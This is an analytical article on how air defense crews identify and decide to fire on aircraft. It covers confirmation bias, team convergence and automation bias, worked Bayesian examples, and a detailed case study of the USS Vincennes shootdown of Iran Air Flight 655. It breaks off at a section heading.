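# Confirmation bias and team convergence in automated targeting decisions under time pressure

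## How a crew decides whether to fire

Air defense crews find and shoot down aircraft and missiles that threaten a ship, a base or a city. They work mostly from symbols on a screen. Nearly everything they watch is harmless, the readings are partial and sometimes contradict one another, and a real attack may leave them about a minute to respond. Crews have shot down airliners and their own side's jets, in some cases when evidence against their identification was already available to the crew. In the best-known case, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people aboard, in 1988 because its crew believed it was an F-14 fighter.

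Psychologists and investigators often attribute such errors to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for a belief already held. They also point to the way a team settles on one answer and the trust people place in machines. Planners who use software to pick ground targets face similar difficulties, usually at a slower pace. People apply these explanations loosely after a disaster, when everyone knows the right answer. Applying them more carefully requires some understanding of what a crew does in those few minutes and what an unbiased crew would conclude from the same reports.

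### From the first echo to the launch

On a warship, sensor reports come together in the combat information center, where officers decide whether to fire on a target. The process begins with detection, when a radar pulse bounces off something and an echo comes back. Once a computer or an operator judges that the echoes come from a real object, the system opens a track, which is a running record with a number, position, speed and height. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on the subject, defines a track as "a digital representation of an object". From then on, the crew works from the track, which can stop matching the aircraft if two aircraft fly close together or if one passes behind a mountain and comes out again.

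Next, the crew or the system identifies the track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Commanders approve the criteria in advance, and the crew works through them as a logic tree for as long as the track stays in the area. A newer edition of the doctrine came out in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* notes that this edition changed one word in the definition of combat identification, which is identification that supports a decision to shoot.

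If the track still looks suspicious and time allows, the crew warns the aircraft by radio to turn away, describing it by its position, course and speed. A turn is good evidence that the aircraft is not hostile. The crew can infer little from silence, because a civilian pilot may have his radio on another frequency or may not realize that the warning is meant for him.

The crew then needs permission to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the authority to identify a track, the authority to prepare an engagement (by pointing a fire-control radar at the target, say) and the authority to fire. One unit may hold both of the last two, but the decision to fire remains separate. A distant commander can reserve that decision, although every unit retains the right of self-defense. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years around the US Army's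 Patriot missile system, describes a control sequence in which an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

A missile that radar first detects at 25 km, flying at 300 m/s, reaches the ship in about 83 seconds. To destroy it at least 5 km away with an interceptor that averages 900 m/s, the crew must launch within about 61 seconds of detection. A ten-second pause to check one reading uses about a sixth of that time. Crews usually have more time with aircraft. One detected at 80 km and flying at 200 m/s takes 400 seconds to reach the ship, but if it might carry a missile with a range of 30 km, the crew has only 250 seconds before it could fire.

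### The evidence, and how it fails

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is an exchange of radio signals between a ship and an aircraft. According to RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*, the ship sends coded pulses, commonly at 1030 MHz. A transponder on the aircraft decodes them and, if the code is correct, replies at 1090 MHz with pulses far stronger than the aircraft's radar echo. Airliners carry related transponders for air traffic control.

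An identification friend or foe (IFF) query can only confirm friends. An enemy does not give the right answer, but neither does a friend with a broken set, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a study for the US Congress. A British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was probably such a friend. The board of inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely reason for the missing reply, and added that the cockpit may have given the two airmen no sign of it, according to Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017). Months before the shootdown, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) had called Mode 4, the encrypted military code then in use, the primary means of identifying friends, and had told commanders to prepare for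 conditions in which it did not work normally. Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, adds a last query just before weapons release. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office of operational testing, describes this as a final attempt to get a valid reply, even from a transponder in standby.

American guidance has differed on whether a crew should treat an aircraft as hostile when it fails to answer an identification query correctly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that instructed crews short of time to assume that a contact without the correct reply was an enemy. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment argued that in wars where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so a missing reply would probably not justify firing. Both can be right, depending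 on what share of the aircraft are enemies. Suppose one friendly aircraft in twenty has a faulty transponder and no enemy ever answers correctly. If one of 100 aircraft is an enemy, about six will fail to answer correctly, and five of those will be friendly. If 50 are enemies, 52 or 53 will fail to answer correctly, and all but two or three of those will be hostile.

Height and speed come from the radar or the aircraft's transponder. A departing airliner climbs, while an attacker may descend toward its target, so the trend matters more than any single value. But identifying a trend takes several readings, so an operator has to remember the earlier numbers or find them again, and a number read from the wrong track is worse than having no number.

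Radar emissions can indicate an aircraft's type, since each radar has characteristic frequencies, pulse shape and repetition rate. A pilot can prevent this by leaving the radar off. The method also loses much of its value when both sides fly the same equipment, as they did in the Persian Gulf War of 1991. A related technique detects the slight frequency shift that spinning engine blades cause in a radar echo. This identifies only the engine, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same one.

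In what the doctrine calls procedural identification, a crew judges an aircraft by whether it keeps to flight schedules and agreed air corridors. The crew treats as friendly any aircraft that follows them, and may assume that one that doesn't is hostile unless positive evidence identifies it. A late departure or a diversion around a storm can therefore make an airliner look hostile. An enemy can also watch where friendly aircraft fly and use the same corridor.

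Reports from other units can establish an aircraft's identity, for example when a radar aircraft has tracked it since takeoff from an enemy airfield, but they can also spread errors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that participants in an air defense network may not all see the same identification data, because their data links and displays differ. Their doctrine also permits a crew to extend one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it, a practice it calls "guilt by association".

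### Degrees of automation

In the simplest setup, a computer only draws the tracks and people do the rest. For setups with more automation, Kahn and colleagues find that the settings of Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, are much alike. In manual identification, the operator weighs position, speed, IFF and emissions and labels the track. In automatic identification, the system labels it using preset criteria. In another setting, the system picks out threatening targets, which a person must then engage. In the most automated mode, the system fires on any track that meets the criteria unless a person stops it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx, a close-in gun system for ships, among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

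Settings between manual and fully automatic control are easy to underrate. A person who fires on a track that software has already labeled hostile controls the launch, but perhaps not the judgment that the track is hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky, but they list mistaken identification, attacks on civilians and accidental protection of the enemy among its possible results.

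Speed is a serious argument for automation. Hawley, a critic of how the Army has used Patriot, grants that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on handling each one, and that trusting the machine too little is also a failure. But he objects that such software handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly and that people make poor monitors. After uneventful hours, they have to rebuild a picture of the whole situation within seconds.

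### The firing threshold

How sure should a crew be? Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, C_F the cost of firing on a non-hostile track and C_M the cost of sparing a hostile one. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_M. Firing is therefore the cheaper course when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If C_M is four times C_F, the threshold is 0.2. A crew that follows the rule and fires when p is just above 0.2 will be wrong almost four times in five, so a mistaken shootdown does not by itself show that anyone reasoned badly. C_F and C_M depend on what the track might be. If it could be either an attacker or an airliner carrying as many people as the ship, they are roughly equal and the threshold rises to about 0.5.

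The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the same trade-off. In a simultaneous attack by many aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may accept less certain identification and more friendly fire so that no attacker gets through. In the formula, such an attack raises C_M, which lowers the threshold. Commanders also set a rough threshold by order. "Weapons free" lets a unit fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at tracks it has identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defense or on a direct order.

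A very high threshold for firing has drawbacks. Patriot batteries spent the 1991 war on permanent hold against aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that there was no ground-to-air friendly fire in the war, although aircraft often strayed into Army air defense areas, and that Patriot played essentially no part in defense against aircraft. *Who Goes There*, another chapter of the same study, identifies a less visible drawback: the danger of friendly fire is the main constraint on using fighters and missiles in the same airspace.

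The formula has no common unit for weighing the loss of a warship against the loss of an airliner, so in practice the commander judges how bad each would be. It also treats the choice as fire or hold, although for much of an engagement the crew can wait and collect more evidence. Waiting is most valuable while the evidence is inconclusive and a decisive reading is seconds away, and it has no value once the last useful launch time has passed.

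### One track, worked in odds

In an example with invented numbers, a crew uses the day's traffic and intelligence to set a prior probability of 0.2 that an unidentified track is hostile. Dividing this by the probability that the track is not hostile gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a hostile track would produce it as a non-hostile one. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds, and odds of x convert back to a probability of x/(1 + x).

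The track first gives a military IFF reply. The crew knows of no friendly military aircraft nearby, so the reply suggests the other side's air force. In this example, such a reply is six times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner. The track then climbs, which airliners do eight times as often as attackers. Finally, it gives a civilian reply, which is four times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. This is weaker evidence than the climb because a military pilot can also set a civilian code.

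| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Military IFF reply | 6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Climb | 1/8 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Civilian code | 1/4 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the crew holds fire. If it had been forced to decide after the first reply, at 0.6, the rule would have required it to fire.

If an operator instead misreads the climb as a descent, with a ratio of 8, and the crew ignores the civilian code, the odds rise from 1.5 to 12 and the probability to 0.92. The misreading raises the probability more than ignoring the code does. With the misreading alone, the probability is still 0.75. If the crew reads the climb correctly but ignores the code, it is 0.16, which is below the threshold.

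This looks like confirmation bias, which means seeking, reading or weighting evidence in favor of an existing belief more than the evidence and the prior probability justify. The National Research Council's *Cognitive Biases* (2015) cites the 1988 shootdown as a possible case, in which tension and earlier incidents led the crew to give too much weight to signs of a military aircraft. But the figure of 0.92 does not prove bias, because a cramped display or a simple slip can also cause an operator to misread a climb as a descent. The error is confirmation bias only if the belief caused it, so that the same operator would have read the same digits correctly under an airliner's label. Investigators can't rerun a shootdown to test this, but they can check whether the errors consistently favor one identification, since plain slips should sometimes favor the other. Experimenters can also test whether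 the order of reports matters. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so an officer whose conclusion depends on which report came first has departed from the rule, as some formal models of biased reading describe.

A crew can also be right to keep an identification despite contrary evidence. Suppose the crew has good grounds for a prior of 0.95, perhaps because a radar aircraft followed the track from an enemy airfield during a raid. The same three pieces of evidence, read accurately and given full weight, lower the probability to 0.78, and the rule still supports firing. To an observer, the crew would appear to ignore a climb and a civilian code. Any dispute should then be about whether the crew had real grounds for the 0.95 or based it on fear and a vague warning.

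A crew may also discount a reading because its source is unreliable. Suppose 80 percent of airliners climb and 10 percent descend, with the shares reversed for attackers. If climbs and descents are reported the wrong way round one time in five, the likelihood ratio of attacker to airliner for a reported climb rises from 0.125 to about 0.36, so the report is weaker evidence of an airliner. The ratio stays below 1 for any error rate below one half, so even a crew with good reason to give a reported climb little weight has no grounds for counting it as a sign of attack.

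Most of these judgments involve several people. Team convergence occurs when team members come to share one identification, whether through evidence or through each other's statements. A crew often needs this, as when the only operator with the height on his screen tells the others and they correct themselves. But convergence can mislead a crew that treats agreement as evidence. Suppose one operator reports the military reply and two others repeat it. There is still only one reply, so the probability remains 0.6. A commander who mistakes these for three independent reports multiplies the odds by 6 three times and arrives at 0.98.

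Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, more than the machine's accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert came. A crew should assign a machine's label a likelihood ratio, as it would any other report, based on how often the system has been right about similar tracks. If the software derived "hostile" from the same IFF reply that the crew has already counted, the label adds no new evidence. Confirmation bias and automation bias can also have opposite effects. A crew convinced that a track is descending may disregard a display that correctly shows a climb, and training the crew to doubt the machine would make that error worse.

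## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

The USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, during the airliner's scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. Few shootdowns are as well documented, because the ship's computers recorded sensor data and many of the operators' button presses. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could therefore compare these records with the crew's memories. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments from two senior reviewers, General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

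Investigators could not determine from the records what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles. The list of voice circuits that the ship taped also leaves out the internal net on which the crew passed reports about the aircraft, so the inquiry had to rely on people's memories of what was said there.

### A ship already in a fight

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. American warships began escorting Kuwaiti tankers there in 1987. That May an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and US commanders then received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. In April 1988, during American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, Iranian F-4 fighters scrambled from Bandar Abbas, and the cruiser USS Wainwright damaged one that kept approaching despite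 repeated warnings.

In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. F-14s flew patrols from there every day from 25 June to 2 July. The task force told the Vincennes about the move and warned of Iranian retaliation for recent Iraqi successes, especially over the Fourth of July weekend. It directed ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A standing order described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that would seem to behave normally until the last moment. An officer who took that order literally would have had little reason to consider an aircraft safe because it behaved like an airliner.

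On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired near the Vincennes's helicopter. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, describes the burst in *The Fog of War* as ten rounds of machine-gun fire and probably a warning. Captain William Rogers took the ship toward the boats at full speed, entered Iranian territorial waters, and opened fire on them four minutes before Flight 655 took off. The maneuvering left the Vincennes about one nautical mile west of the centerline of Amber 59, the air corridor from Bandar Abbas to Dubai.

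### From takeoff to launch

Times below are in Greenwich Mean Time, three and a half hours behind Iranian time, and miles are nautical miles (1.85 km).

Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detected it at a range of 47 miles and an altitude of 900 feet. The identification supervisor, the operator responsible for labeling aircraft, checked the list of civilian flights but found no match. Cox attributes this failure partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

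**06:49.** The crew began warning the aircraft by radio.

At 06:50, the identification supervisor announced on the internal net that the track had given a military IFF reply, Mode II code 1100, and was possibly an F-14. Navy intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. Another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. In the same minute, the forward gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from the consoles.

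At 06:51, Rogers's air warfare adviser told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no time to verify the report, and his flagship's link for receiving other ships' tracks was down. Meanwhile, an officer on the Vincennes who had watched the track rise slowly to 8,000 or 9,000 feet told Rogers and the adviser that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers acknowledged him, but the track remained labeled as an F-14.

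At 06:52, the aircraft was 20 miles from the ship. Rogers held his fire, in part because the ship had detected no fighter radar, and ordered a fire-control radar pointed at it.

At 06:53 the aircraft was 16 miles away, at 11,230 feet and climbing. The tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator, began calling out its range and height whenever the internal net was free. According to the inquiry, the heights Rogers received were correct until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. After that, the coordinator reported that it was descending.

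Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first missile launched 17 seconds later, when the aircraft was 10 miles away at 12,950 feet. The missiles hit the aircraft at 06:54:43, at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board.

Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

### The evidence, item by item

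| Evidence | What the sensors recorded | What the crew reported | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian code | Mode III code 6760 for the whole flight | A Mode III reply, though several operators remembered the wrong digits | Operators at their consoles; Rogers did not list it among his reasons |
| Military code | None on this track; a stray reply on a separate query box | Mode II code 1100, "F-14" | The internal net, the adviser, Rogers; the task force commander heard "F-14" |
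| Height | A steady climb | Correct heights until 15 miles, then a descent | The adviser and Rogers |
| Speed | A gradual rise to 385 knots | Rising speed; 445 knots in the ship's later report | The adviser and Rogers |
| Air corridor | Inside the 20-mile-wide corridor, about 3.4 miles from its centerline | Off the centerline | The adviser and Rogers |
| Fighter radar | No emissions | No emissions | Rogers |
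| Warnings | No reply and no turn away | No reply and no turn away | The adviser, Rogers and the task force commander |

Several of these items could hardly distinguish an airliner from a fighter. The Airbus A300 normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and the Navy had seen Iranian F-14s patrol at 350 to 400. An F-14 can fly with its radar off. Rogers thought that airliners kept to the exact centerline of a corridor, so he treated the aircraft's offset as evidence that it was not an airliner, although it was well inside its lane. He also gave weight to its steady approach on a constant bearing, but his ship was almost on the centerline, so any airliner on that route would have come straight at him.

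The unanswered warnings were also weaker evidence of hostility than they seemed. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency, three on the civilian distress frequency and none on the air traffic control frequencies. The task force's briefing for arriving ships had advised that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. As the crew became more certain, its messages on that frequency changed from "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to "Iranian fighter" and then "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot would have had no reason to think the later messages were meant for him. Ghasemi (2004), in *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization made a similar criticism and that the pilot was talking to Bandar Abbas controllers in English seconds before the launch. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the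 distress frequency.

The civilian code was weaker evidence for an airliner than it may appear, because Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and sometimes followed civilian routes. The climb was better evidence, but the crew reported it as a descent.

### Screens without height

Rogers and his senior officers worked from four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed the situation as a flat map. The screens could show a track's position, course, speed and label, but not its height in real time. To find the height, an operator had to select the track at his own console and read the number on a small display. The inquiry's list of that display's contents includes height, speed, range and IFF replies, but no rate of climb, so operators had to work out any trend in height from memory. The "F-14" tag, by contrast, stayed next to the track on a large screen for everyone to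 see.

Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and putting the most important data where the captain could see it without looking back and forth between displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. The disaster also prompted a Navy research program on how to present such evidence.

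Poor displays largely explain why Rogers did not notice the climb, but they explain less about the two men he relied on. The coordinator's and air warfare adviser's consoles both displayed an accurate, rising altitude throughout. Crist wrote that the adviser could have seen the error by looking at his console. The adviser testified that he trusted the men reporting to him and "had no reason to doubt them".

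The false military code had a mechanical cause. Aegis queried every track automatically at one-minute intervals and attached any IFF reply to the track that sent it. For Flight 655 it recorded only the civilian code. The identification supervisor was also using a separate query box, which picked up replies from a set distance known as the range gate. He set the gate at Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so any reply from the airfield during that time would appear on the box as if it came from the aircraft he had selected.

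The airfield is normally too far away for a ship to receive a reply from an aircraft on the ground, but that morning a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them much farther than usual. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, possibly an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport, could have sent the reply. The supervisor may therefore have read a real code accurately but attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

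Some of the crew also believed that the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14, but the room's staff denied it. Fogarty thought they probably had raised the alarm, while Crist accepted their denial. If Crist was right, operators who combined this supposed warning with the IFF reply were treating one report as two.

### The captain of the USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking Flight 655 and was the only other ship that could have corrected the Vincennes using its own radar data. The third American warship in the fight, the USS Elmer Montgomery, never had Flight 655 on radar. A radar plane from the carrier USS Forrestal joined the ships' data network but did not detect the flight.

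According to Cox, Commander David Carlson of the Sides ordered radio warnings and then pointed his missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter pilot would probably have reacted, because fighters usually carry a receiver that alerts the pilot to such a radar, but this aircraft did not respond. It was also climbing and emitting no fighter radar, and Carlson judged it to be an airliner. He assumed the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave Rogers a better picture than his own, and did not transmit his assessment.

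The U.S. Department of Defense report is less definite about what he concluded. It records that he considered the aircraft no threat because of how far from the Sides it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and earlier experience. Since he considered the F-14's limitations, he may not have ruled out that the aircraft was one, and it is uncertain whether he could have told Rogers "that is an airliner" or only "I don't think it will attack".

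One man on the Sides identified the track as the regular "Haj" flight, as the crews called Flight 655. A shipmate remembered this being reported to the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall it. An observer remembered people in the room yelling about a commercial aircraft.

According to the inquiry, Carlson made his judgment in the minute beginning at 06:53, so he had at most about a minute before Rogers turned the key. A message that the aircraft was climbing and using a civilian code would have taken a few seconds to send. It might not have worked, since Rogers had already heard "possible COMAIR" from his own officer. But that was only a suggestion, and a second ship could have supported it with readings from its own radar.

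On the Vincennes, the same radar test seemed to have the opposite result. The air warfare adviser recalled that the aircraft appeared to veer toward the Montgomery after Rogers ordered the fire-control radar pointed at it. But the Vincennes's recordings show the aircraft on a course of 210 degrees at 06:52 and 211 degrees two minutes later.

### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty could not reconcile the crew's testimony with the recordings, so he asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived in Bahrain after the hearing had ended. His opinions draw heavily on their conclusions. He wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role" in the incident. After the coordinator and the identification supervisor became convinced that they were watching an F-14, the coordinator appears to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to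 make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", which the inquiry called scenario fulfillment.

The inquiry also described how the coordinator's error came to dominate the room. The officer who would normally have coordinated air defense was inexperienced, and Rogers's reorganization of the watch had left him working mainly as a console operator. The coordinator thought him weak and took over the lead. The coordinator feared that the gunboats were distracting everyone from the aircraft, so he repeated his reports during every pause on the net, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Crowe noted that three other men supported his belief that the aircraft was descending, but that it was "not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently".

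The number of witnesses is weak evidence. Interviews began three days after the shootdown, after the men had had time to talk, and some of what they remembered happened after the launch. One operator remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. Fogarty matched this altitude to the wreck of the airliner, which fell through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit. The ship's report on the day of the shootdown also gave 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe repeated the mistake when he first told reporters that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

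Fogarty's report also contains a simpler explanation for the reported descent. The coordinator may have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or he may have read out the range in place of the altitude. Crist gives the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile. An approaching aircraft would appear to descend at exactly that rate if someone read its range at 11, 10 and 9 miles as its altitude in thousands of feet. The coordinator's recollection also fits this explanation, as he remembered no change in altitude until 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Swapping two adjacent numbers on a heeling ship doesn't require an unconscious motive, although the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 may help explain why nobody questioned the error.

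The best evidence for bias comes from a less famous episode. After the report of a military code, the coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a civilian reply. This counted against the F-14 identification, because an aircraft that was really sending Mode II code 1100 should probably have sent it again. Yet in the same minute he reported the track to other ships as an F-14, apparently giving the reply little weight. The episode is not conclusive, because a military pilot can switch a mode off.

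A stray reply and a badly placed range gate can account for the crew's initial belief that the aircraft was an F-14, which they had good reason to expect. Scenario fulfillment does not explain how that belief started. The effect of the reported descent on the decision to fire is uncertain. Crowe put the first report of it 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire and doubted it was decisive. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. The coordinator testified that he reported the descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine. On the recordings, the aircraft was at 12 miles at 06:54:00 and at 10 miles 22 seconds later, which would put his first report at about the moment Rogers turned the key, or a few seconds after. Rogers and his adviser both remembered hearing it in time.

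### Two aircraft numbered 4474

Rogers's defenders explain the descent differently, saying that someone correctly read another aircraft's data. American and allied ships shared their tracks over a data network called Link 11. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but its system adopted the number 4131 after the Sides reported the airliner under that number. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the network and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast.

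In Cox's account, Rogers asked about the contact by its old number, 4474, and an operator replied that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. The reply was correct, but it described a US Navy jet descending to its carrier. If Cox is right, the operator did not misperceive anything, and we don't need a theory about expectations to explain the reply.

The recordings offer some support. At 06:52 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track was a jet 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 knots, and the ship's report gave the same figure. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, so the jet is an obvious source for the higher speed. One operator also remembered announcing a descent, without giving a track number, when the aircraft was between 25 and 20 miles away, which places the announcement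 at around 06:52.

The timing also suggests that the coordinator was probably not reading his reports of a descent from the jet's track. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, which can't have been much later than 06:53:45, and the coordinator's reports came at about that time or later. An earlier mix-up could still have introduced the idea that the aircraft was diving, but the inquiry's timeline does not include Rogers's question, and no recording of the internal net exists to confirm it.

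Fogarty found that two aircraft never shared the number 4131 on the network, and concluded that no "track crossover problem" had occurred. This finding concerns the computers and leaves open the possibility that a person used an out-of-date number. The inquiry's timeline shows 4474 attached first to the airliner and then to the jet.

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined the question using regression and correlation analysis. She compared the heights, ranges and speeds in the ship's data with those that witnesses remembered, and she interviewed Rogers. She concluded that her results supported his argument about the track number and a second aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, treats the exchange of track numbers as one possible explanation.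 Dotterway's comparison can show whether the crew's memories resemble another aircraft's flight path, but it is less able to establish what anyone saw before the launch, because some of those memories came from watching the airliner fall.

Dotterway's broader argument is about the ship's organization. She attributes the shootdown mainly to the failure to tell two aircraft apart, and that failure to a lack of negative feedback. Negative feedback is a signal that pushes a system back toward its correct state, as a thermostat does when a room gets too hot. She gives stress less weight than the inquiry did.

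Many of Fogarty's own findings fit this account. Nothing alerted the crew when track number 4474 was reassigned to another aircraft, or when the range gate did not follow Flight 655. Rogers had moved the job of advising him on air defense from its usual post to an officer who also handled the radio link to the task force commander. Crist believed that this removed a check on reports from the air defense operators. Crowe recommended that one of the two air defense officers confirm any important report that arrives just as the captain is about to fire. On the Vincennes, that would have meant reading one number on a console, which would have taken perhaps two of the roughly 20 seconds remaining.

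Missing feedback explains why the mistake went uncorrected, but not what caused it. The cause could have been a track-number error, a confusion of range and altitude, or scenario fulfillment. In any of these cases, a second person reading the altitude of track 4131 would probably have caught the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending.

### Klein's objection

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, rejects the inquiry's explanation in his book *Sources of Power*, extracts of which Collins published in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*. Klein doubts that trained men would misreport unambiguous numbers. In his account, the crew was in an unexpected battle, believed an F-14 might be coming, and accepted more danger to itself by waiting for an answer to its warnings. On this view, the men reasoned sensibly, and the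 fault lay in what they had been led to believe.

Klein also argues that diagnosing bias in hindsight explains nothing if critics can find a bias whatever the outcome. If the aircraft had been an F-14 and Rogers had held his fire and lost the ship, critics would have accused him of ignoring the base rate, meaning how often such contacts turn out to be hostile. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft accounted for 83 percent of the challenges and commercial aircraft for 1.3 percent.

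Collins is not sure that challenged aircraft provide the right base rate. There is good reason for doubt, because crews chose which aircraft to challenge and mostly left alone the airliners that were easy to recognize. Departures from Bandar Abbas provide another base rate. The inquiry lists ten civilian flights for 3 July under six flight numbers. Iranian fighters had flown 25 two-plane patrols from the airfield in the first half of June, or nearly two a day, and F-14s flew about one patrol a day at the end of the month. These figures suggest that perhaps a quarter to a third of departures were military. The gunfight would raise that share, because Iranian fighters had taken off during the battle in April, but the estimate is far below 83 percent.

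Klein's figures make it likely that the aircraft was an Iranian warplane, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would attack. American ships challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times that month, and none of those challenges preceded a confirmed attack. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February.

Klein's complaint about hindsight is fair when someone infers bias from the outcome alone. But an operator's report can be checked against his console without considering the outcome. If the console displays a climb and he reports a descent, he is wrong whether the aircraft is an F-14 or an Airbus. The false premise of an F-14 can't by itself explain a mistaken report of descent, since an operator who believes he is watching a fighter can still read its altitude. Klein's account therefore needs a separate cause for that report, such as the jet over the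 Gulf of Oman or the swapped range.

His doubts about the laboratory comparison are better founded. One expert who reviewed the case for Congress cited a 1949 experiment in which people briefly saw playing cards printed in the wrong color and named the card they expected. Unlike those subjects, the coordinator could look at his display repeatedly, but he was doing so during a gun battle.

### What Aegis did and did not identify

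Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the sailors, rather than Aegis, were at fault. Aegis accurately measured a climb and recorded a civilian code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner from those readings, so the crew did not overrule a correct identification. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to make that judgment.

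The radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. At least one automatic identification rule was active, but it applied to tracks moving at 1,150 knots or more, which it would have labeled "assumed enemy". An operator entered the "F-14" label on the screen. The ship's equipment also introduced an error, because the misleading military reply came from the query box.

Fogarty made the claim more carefully, writing that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the information in the ship's command and decision computers. Crowe was less confident that better information would have saved the airliner. He argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have kept its original label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

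## Experiments on the order in which officers receive evidence

Admiral Fogarty's inquiry could study only one crew and one sequence of reports, so nobody can say whether the crew of the Vincennes would have identified the aircraft as an airliner if the civilian code had reached them before the military one. An experiment can test the effect of order by giving two groups of officers the same reports in different orders. Because both groups have the same facts and equipment, neither can explain a difference in their conclusions.

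Psychologists call it an order effect when the same evidence leads to different judgments depending on the order in which it arrives. In a primacy effect, people give too much weight to early items, and in a recency effect, to late ones. Confirmation bias should produce primacy, because people who already hold a belief tend to interpret later reports as supporting it. Experiments with air defense officers have found both effects, so they only partly support the usual explanation of the Vincennes shootdown.

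### Why the latest report can count for too much

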